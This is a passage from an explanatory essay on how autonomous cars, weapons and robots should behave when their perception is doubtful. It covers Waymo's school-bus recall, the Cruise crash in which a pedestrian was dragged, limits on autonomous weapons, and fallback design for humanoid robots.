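The same design would suit school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars had been passing buses with flashing lights or extended stop arms. The cars stopped or slowed correctly, but then moved off because the software inferred that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. This began after an update to how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. In November 2025, it changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer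 took priority over waiting for the bus.

That fixed one cause of the mistake, but it could not prevent the incident in Austin in January 2026, when a remote assistant wrongly told a stopped car that the bus had no active signals. With a latching interlock, the car would have waited until its own cameras showed the lights off and the arm folded away, or until a second person confirmed it. Cars would sometimes get stuck behind a bus with a faulty stop arm, but that seems a minor drawback.

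NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and it has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Citations are a weak measure because they depend on someone recording the car and reporting it.

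Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating its cars at the times when pupils usually travel to and from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. This limit is much simpler, since enforcing it requires only a clock and a calendar. If it covered three hours a day on 180 school days, it would keep the cars off the road for about 6% of the year, though that would include some of the busiest hours for taxis. Waymo declined, saying its software changes were enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

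A ban during the morning school run would have prevented the January incident, which happened at 7:55 a.m. But according to the NTSB, six vehicles passed that bus and only one was Waymo's, so replacing robotaxis with human drivers would not necessarily have made the children safer. The stronger argument for the ban was that Waymo could have lifted it once enough supervised driving had shown that the software fix worked.

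### Limits on weapons

For autonomous weapons, the equivalent limits cover area, duration and type of target. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires some form of limit on area and duration, and the ICRC wants a treaty to limit all three. A weapon can enforce limits on area and duration without perceiving its target.

These limits reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose drones are attacking enemy lorries in an area where two civilian lorries an hour enter each square kilometre, and their software mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a military one. If the drones search 10 square kilometres for half an hour, they will encounter 10 civilian lorries and make an average of 0.01 wrongful attacks. If they search 100 square kilometres for six hours with the same software, they will encounter 1,200 civilian lorries and make an average of 1.2 wrongful attacks.

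Treaty law already limits how long some weapons can stay active. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. These mechanisms don't enable a mine to distinguish a soldier from a child while it is active.

A limit on the type of target still depends on perception, but it can make correct perception easier. A weapon that attacks only objects emitting a particular military radar signal is unlikely to hit a bus. The limit has to be narrow to be useful. Patriot's criteria in 2003 were too broad, and criteria restricted to missiles that Iraq might have had could have excluded the Tornado.

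Limits on area help least in air defence, because friendly aircraft return through the same airspace that the weapon protects. USS Gettysburg fired at jets approaching their own carrier, and any sensible limit on area would have let it fire there. A limit on duration would be more useful. If a weapons free order expired after 15 minutes unless a commander renewed it, a crew couldn't still be acting on the original order hours after the attack that justified it.

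## What the machine does instead of acting

A machine's fallback is what it does when it is not allowed to carry out its intended action. For example, an action gate can stop a robotaxi from entering a junction, but a car stopped in the road can also endanger people. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a fallback is needed, so the machine may have to choose and carry it out using the same doubtful perception that caused the problem.

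### The minimal risk condition

For cars, the standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation. When a system fails or the car leaves the conditions engineers designed it for, the fallback aims to reach a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may stop where it is, pull out of traffic or drive back to its depot. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, must do this by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over.

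Koopman notes that a "minimal risk condition" only has to lower the risk, not minimize it. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), adds that the definition is nearly circular. If the condition is whatever safe state a car can reach, then a car that can only stop in its lane always reaches it and so qualifies as level 4.

Smith would distinguish the condition a car can reach from the condition people should expect it to reach. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a perfect driving system could only stop in the lane, so people should expect no more than that. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do, but people should still expect it to reach the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. By this standard, a car that stops in a traffic lane because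 it mistook a shadow for a wall has also failed.

The right way to stop also depends on the setting. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* suggests that a highway car with a minor sensor fault should stop on the hard shoulder, but that a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar should stop immediately.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not prescribe a single final state for the car, which could, for example, stop in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. In April, before the vote, SAE commented that the text used the term "mitigated risk condition" and required no report when a car reached that condition in an unsafe place, according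 to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Without such reports, regulators will find it harder to learn where stopping is dangerous.

### No fallback is safe everywhere

The simplest fallback for most machines is to stop or switch off, and each of the machines below can do serious harm that way:

| Machine | Simplest fallback | Possible harm | Alternative | What the alternative requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
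| Robotaxi | Stop in the lane | Blocks an ambulance | Pull over | A clear path and a correct map |
| Robot lifting a patient | Cut the power | Drops the patient | Hold still, then lower the patient | Brakes that engage without power |
| Two-legged robot | Cut the power | Falls on somebody | Kneel, then cut the power | Working balance control |
| Warship | Hold fire | A missile hits the ship | Use decoys and jamming | Time, and no other ship in the way |

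A stop can go wrong in several ways, as Waymo's cars have shown. On 1 March 2026, one blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, as Waymo and the emergency services confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Motor1 reports that a police officer eventually drove the car into a garage. It also describes another Waymo that stopped between railway tracks and a crossing arm. During the San Francisco power cut, more than 1,500 of the company's cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, SFCTA reports.

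The alternatives can also be dangerous. In the Falklands War in 1982, British warships fired chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar, to divert two Argentine Exocet missiles. The missiles apparently then locked on to the merchant ship Atlantic Conveyor, and 12 people died. A robot that stops moving while holding a patient won't drop them, but if its arm is pressing on their chest, the harm increases every minute it stays there.

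### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane when the Nissan hit her and threw her back into it.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators, and Koopman added details from the accompanying legal report:

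| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; braking now would just avoid her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
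| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software inferred where an impact had occurred from the position at which it had last tracked the object. Just before the collision, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the track put her beside the car, so the software treated the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its programmed fallback after a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane. Because its map had the lane's edge wrong, however, it misjudged its position and set off to look for a place to stop.

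Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Cruise had a sensible scale of fallbacks for broken equipment. A car with a moderate fault would pull over, one that had partly lost its main driving functions would steer out of high-risk areas such as junctions and stop, and one that had lost them completely would stop in its lane. But these fallbacks couldn't help a car whose equipment was working and whose software had misread the collision.

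A much cruder check ended the dragging. The left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and the car treated this as a fault and stopped. Otherwise, Koopman writes, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked even though the software never recognised that somebody was under the car. However, the car took three seconds to stop, whereas hard braking from 7.7 mph, the top speed it reached, takes about half a second.

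Exponent's analysis for Cruise concluded that the root cause of the dragging was the software's error about where the car had hit the woman. Koopman puts more weight on the decision to let the car move at all. Cruise's software treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, yet it allowed the car to drive off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Even if the car had hit the woman with its side, as the software concluded, she could have been lying in front of a rear wheel. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic influenced the design.

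Koopman's argument is stronger. Engineers can improve how a car locates an impact, but they can't rule out another mistake, and staying put doesn't depend on locating the impact. A short wait would also have brought in human help, since remote assistants connected within five seconds.

Suppose that after one in 20 such collisions, someone is under or against the car and would be seriously injured if it moved. Suppose also that waiting a minute in a city lane leads to a serious injury once in 10,000 times. Moving would then be 500 times as dangerous as waiting. Even on a freeway, where waiting might lead to a serious injury once in 100 times, moving would be five times as dangerous.

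Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, that would be once every two and a half months to two years. It is unclear from Cruise's description of the fix whether an updated car would still pull over after a real side impact with a person. The company never returned to driverless service and had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

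### Rules for choosing a fallback

A fallback should need less perception than the action it replaces. Cruise's pull-over needed more. To pull over safely, the car needed a correct map, a clear path and the position of everyone nearby, whereas staying put required only brakes. Railway tracks are an exception to the rule, because stopping there needs the least perception but is the most dangerous option. A car will seldom have to stop on the tracks if it waits to enter a level crossing until there is room on the far side.

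Reversible steps are also preferable to irreversible ones. A robot holding a patient can still lower them later, but it can't catch them once it has let go. A ship can launch decoys first and still fire afterwards. But a ship that waits too long loses the chance to fire, and a patient held with the robot's arm across their chest may stop breathing. A reversible step therefore needs a deadline, after which the machine moves on to the next step or a person takes over. Electric patient hoists commonly have an emergency control for lowering the patient if the power fails, and a lifting robot needs an equivalent that a nurse can operate.

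After contact, a machine should stay still until its sensors have established what is around it. Koopman would require a car to wait until the position of every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone under the vehicle, is unambiguous. An approaching train would justify an exception. A robot arm that has pinned a hand against a table might be another exception, since backing off along the path it has just taken usually frees the hand. Reversing a car is less reliable, because it may drive a wheel over the person again.

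Finally, there should be a way to abort the fallback itself. The Cruise assistants connected while the car was still dragging the woman, but it stopped about four seconds later, and their video feed was apparently delayed. For a movement that short, the abort has to be automatic. A car pulling away after a collision could stop at the first unexpected resistance, which would have ended the dragging sooner than the wheel-speed check did.

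### Slowing down and looking again

When its perception is uncertain, a machine can often slow down, look from another angle, collect more data or warn the people nearby, and stop only if the uncertainty remains.

Slowing helps because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The car in the earlier example needs 16 metres to stop from 54 km/h, but only about 7 metres from 36 km/h. The robot arm from the previous section, moving at 1.5 metres per second, had to keep about 1.2 metres from a walking person. At 0.63 metres per second, the same calculation gives about 0.7 metres, so an arm that slows early may not have to stop.

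Charles Richter and Nicholas Roy tested this approach in 2017 on a small robot car that steered by camera. When its novelty detector classified an image as familiar, the car used a neural network to predict collisions. When the image was unfamiliar, the car switched to a simpler, more cautious rule and recorded the new images for training. In familiar surroundings it drove 50% faster than a car that always used the cautious rule. It didn't have to stop in unfamiliar places, but it depended on a novelty detector with the weaknesses described earlier.

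A machine can sometimes resolve doubt by changing its viewpoint when more readings from the same position wouldn't help. In 2019 Douglas Morrison and colleagues had a robot arm pick objects out of a cluttered pile. As the arm reached down, it moved its camera to the positions that would most reduce its uncertainty about where to grip. It succeeded in 80% of attempts and outperformed by 12% a version that used a single view. A second view would also help an arm that can't tell whether a shape behind a box is a hand, provided that moving the camera doesn't bring the arm closer to it.

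A robot can also move out of the way before anyone has to stop. Przemyslaw Lasota and Julie Shah compared two robots in 2015, one that took the shortest path and one that predicted where its human partner would reach and avoided that area. In their task, people working with the second robot were on average 15% farther from the arm and finished 6% sooner.

While the machine collects more evidence, it has to keep its fallbacks available. Rohan Sinha and colleagues built this requirement into the two-stage anomaly detector described earlier, which sends unusual scenes to a slow language model. While the model is working, a drone follows a path from which it can still reach each of its recovery options, such as an alternative landing site. Otherwise, the right answer might arrive too late for the drone to use.

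A warning does little harm, but it works only if people notice it and can get out of the way, which the woman under the Cruise car could not do.

These milder steps, such as slowing down or looking again, also need a trigger, and a mistake the machine makes with high confidence does not provide one.

### Calling off a weapon after launch

Firing a missile isn't always the last decision. A Patriot crew can destroy an interceptor in flight, and a missile that homes in on reflections of a ship's own radar beam loses its guidance if the ship switches off the beam. How useful this is depends on the range. Suppose that an interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and that a crew needs ten seconds after launch to learn of a mistake, decide and send the command:

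| Distance to the target | Flight time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 18 km | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 9 km | 10 seconds | None |

Ten seconds is optimistic, given that almost five minutes passed on USS Gettysburg without an order to cease fire, longer than any of these flights. An abort is most likely to work if somebody keeps checking the target's identity after launch and can send the abort command without asking permission. Aborting by mistake can also be fatal if the target turns out to be a missile and there is no time for another shot.

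Some weapons have a fallback that planners set before launch. The British-French cruise missile Storm Shadow compares images taken near the target with stored data, and if it can't identify the target, it can fly to a chosen crash site. Britain's Brimstone missile can destroy itself if it finds no target in its assigned area. Guns that defend bases against rockets use shells that explode in the air if they miss, so they don't land on houses. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can destroy or deactivate itself electronically.

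Self-destruction prevents harm from a weapon that has missed or found no target, but it doesn't protect people the weapon has mistaken for a target.

A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it attacks, allows more time to correct such a mistake. The small American Switchblade 300 can fly for about 15 minutes, and its operator can call off an attack seconds before impact. Israel's larger Harop can stay up for hours. The operator can keep collecting evidence while the threshold for attacking stays high, as in the sequential test described earlier.

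A drone can wait only until its fuel runs out. An operator who will lose an expensive drone anyway may be tempted to use it on a doubtful target. The threshold rule doesn't justify this, since the price of a drone is tiny compared with the harm of killing the wrong people. Using a drone that can land removes most of the temptation. If the drone can't land, planners should choose an empty place for it to crash. Jamming can also cut the radio link, so a drone that needs an operator's approval should break off if it loses contact. Its software should authenticate abort commands so that an enemy can't send false ones.

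### Robots that fall when they stop

Factory safety has long relied on cutting the power. The international standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting power at once, stopping under control and then cutting power, and stopping under control with the power still on. A fixed arm with brakes can use any of them, but a two-legged robot can't safely use the first because it needs its motors to stay upright.

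If a robot 1.7 metres tall loses power while leaning 5 degrees and topples like a rigid pole, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). If the robot weighs 70 kilograms, the fall releases nearly 600 joules. That is more than 100 times the energy of the arm in the previous section at its force-limited speed, assuming the arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms.

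A better fallback is to kneel or sit down and then cut the power. This takes a second or two of working balance control, so it needs a backup battery and a controller that doesn't share the main software's faults. It also needs a clear patch of floor, so it still relies on perception, though not heavily. If a child is holding the robot's leg, standing still with the power on may be safer until an adult arrives. If no controlled stop is reliable, people have to stay out of the robot's reach and the area where it could fall.

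Most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control, according to the engineering association IEEE (2025). The international standards body ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. ISO listed it as a working draft in June 2025, and a year later it had reached the next stage, a committee draft. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, so the standard may arrive around the middle of 2028.

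Even then, it will apply only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular jobs. Robots in homes and hospitals fall under other standards, although patients and children are less able than trained workers to avoid a falling machine.

### When people exploit a safe stop

A machine that reliably stops when in doubt is easy to stop on purpose. In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that objected to the spread of robotaxis, showed that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a Cruise or Waymo car until somebody removed it. The cone was really there, and the car was right to treat an object on its bonnet as a reason to stop, whereas the deceptive inputs described earlier trick the software into seeing something that isn't there.

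The tactic takes little effort. If one person puts a cone on a car every two minutes, and the company needs 20 minutes to send somebody to each car, ten cars will be out of service at any time. Some people stop cars for worse reasons. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move.

The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians normally wait partly because a human driver might not stop. If they know that a self-driving car always will, they have less reason to wait, and cautious cars may make little progress in busy districts.

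Designers could let a blocked car push forward slowly. This would deter some people, but the car can't reliably tell a man who is harassing a passenger from one who has fainted against the bonnet. By the threshold rule, even a small chance that he has fainted outweighs the delay. Making the car less predictable has a similar drawback, because honest pedestrians also rely on the car to stop.

Operators have better options than force. A remote assistant can look through the cameras, ask a passer-by to remove the cone and call the police if a passenger is in danger. If help from passers-by cut the average delay from 20 minutes to 4, the person with the cones would keep two cars out of service at a time instead of ten. A car with a clear view behind it can sometimes reverse and take another street. After several unexplained stops within a few blocks, the company can route its other cars around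 the area.

Ambulance crews and police need a quicker remedy, such as a hotline answered within seconds and a way to drive the car themselves, as the officer in Austin did. A thief could misuse that access, so the company should confirm who is asking, but quickly enough not to delay an ambulance.
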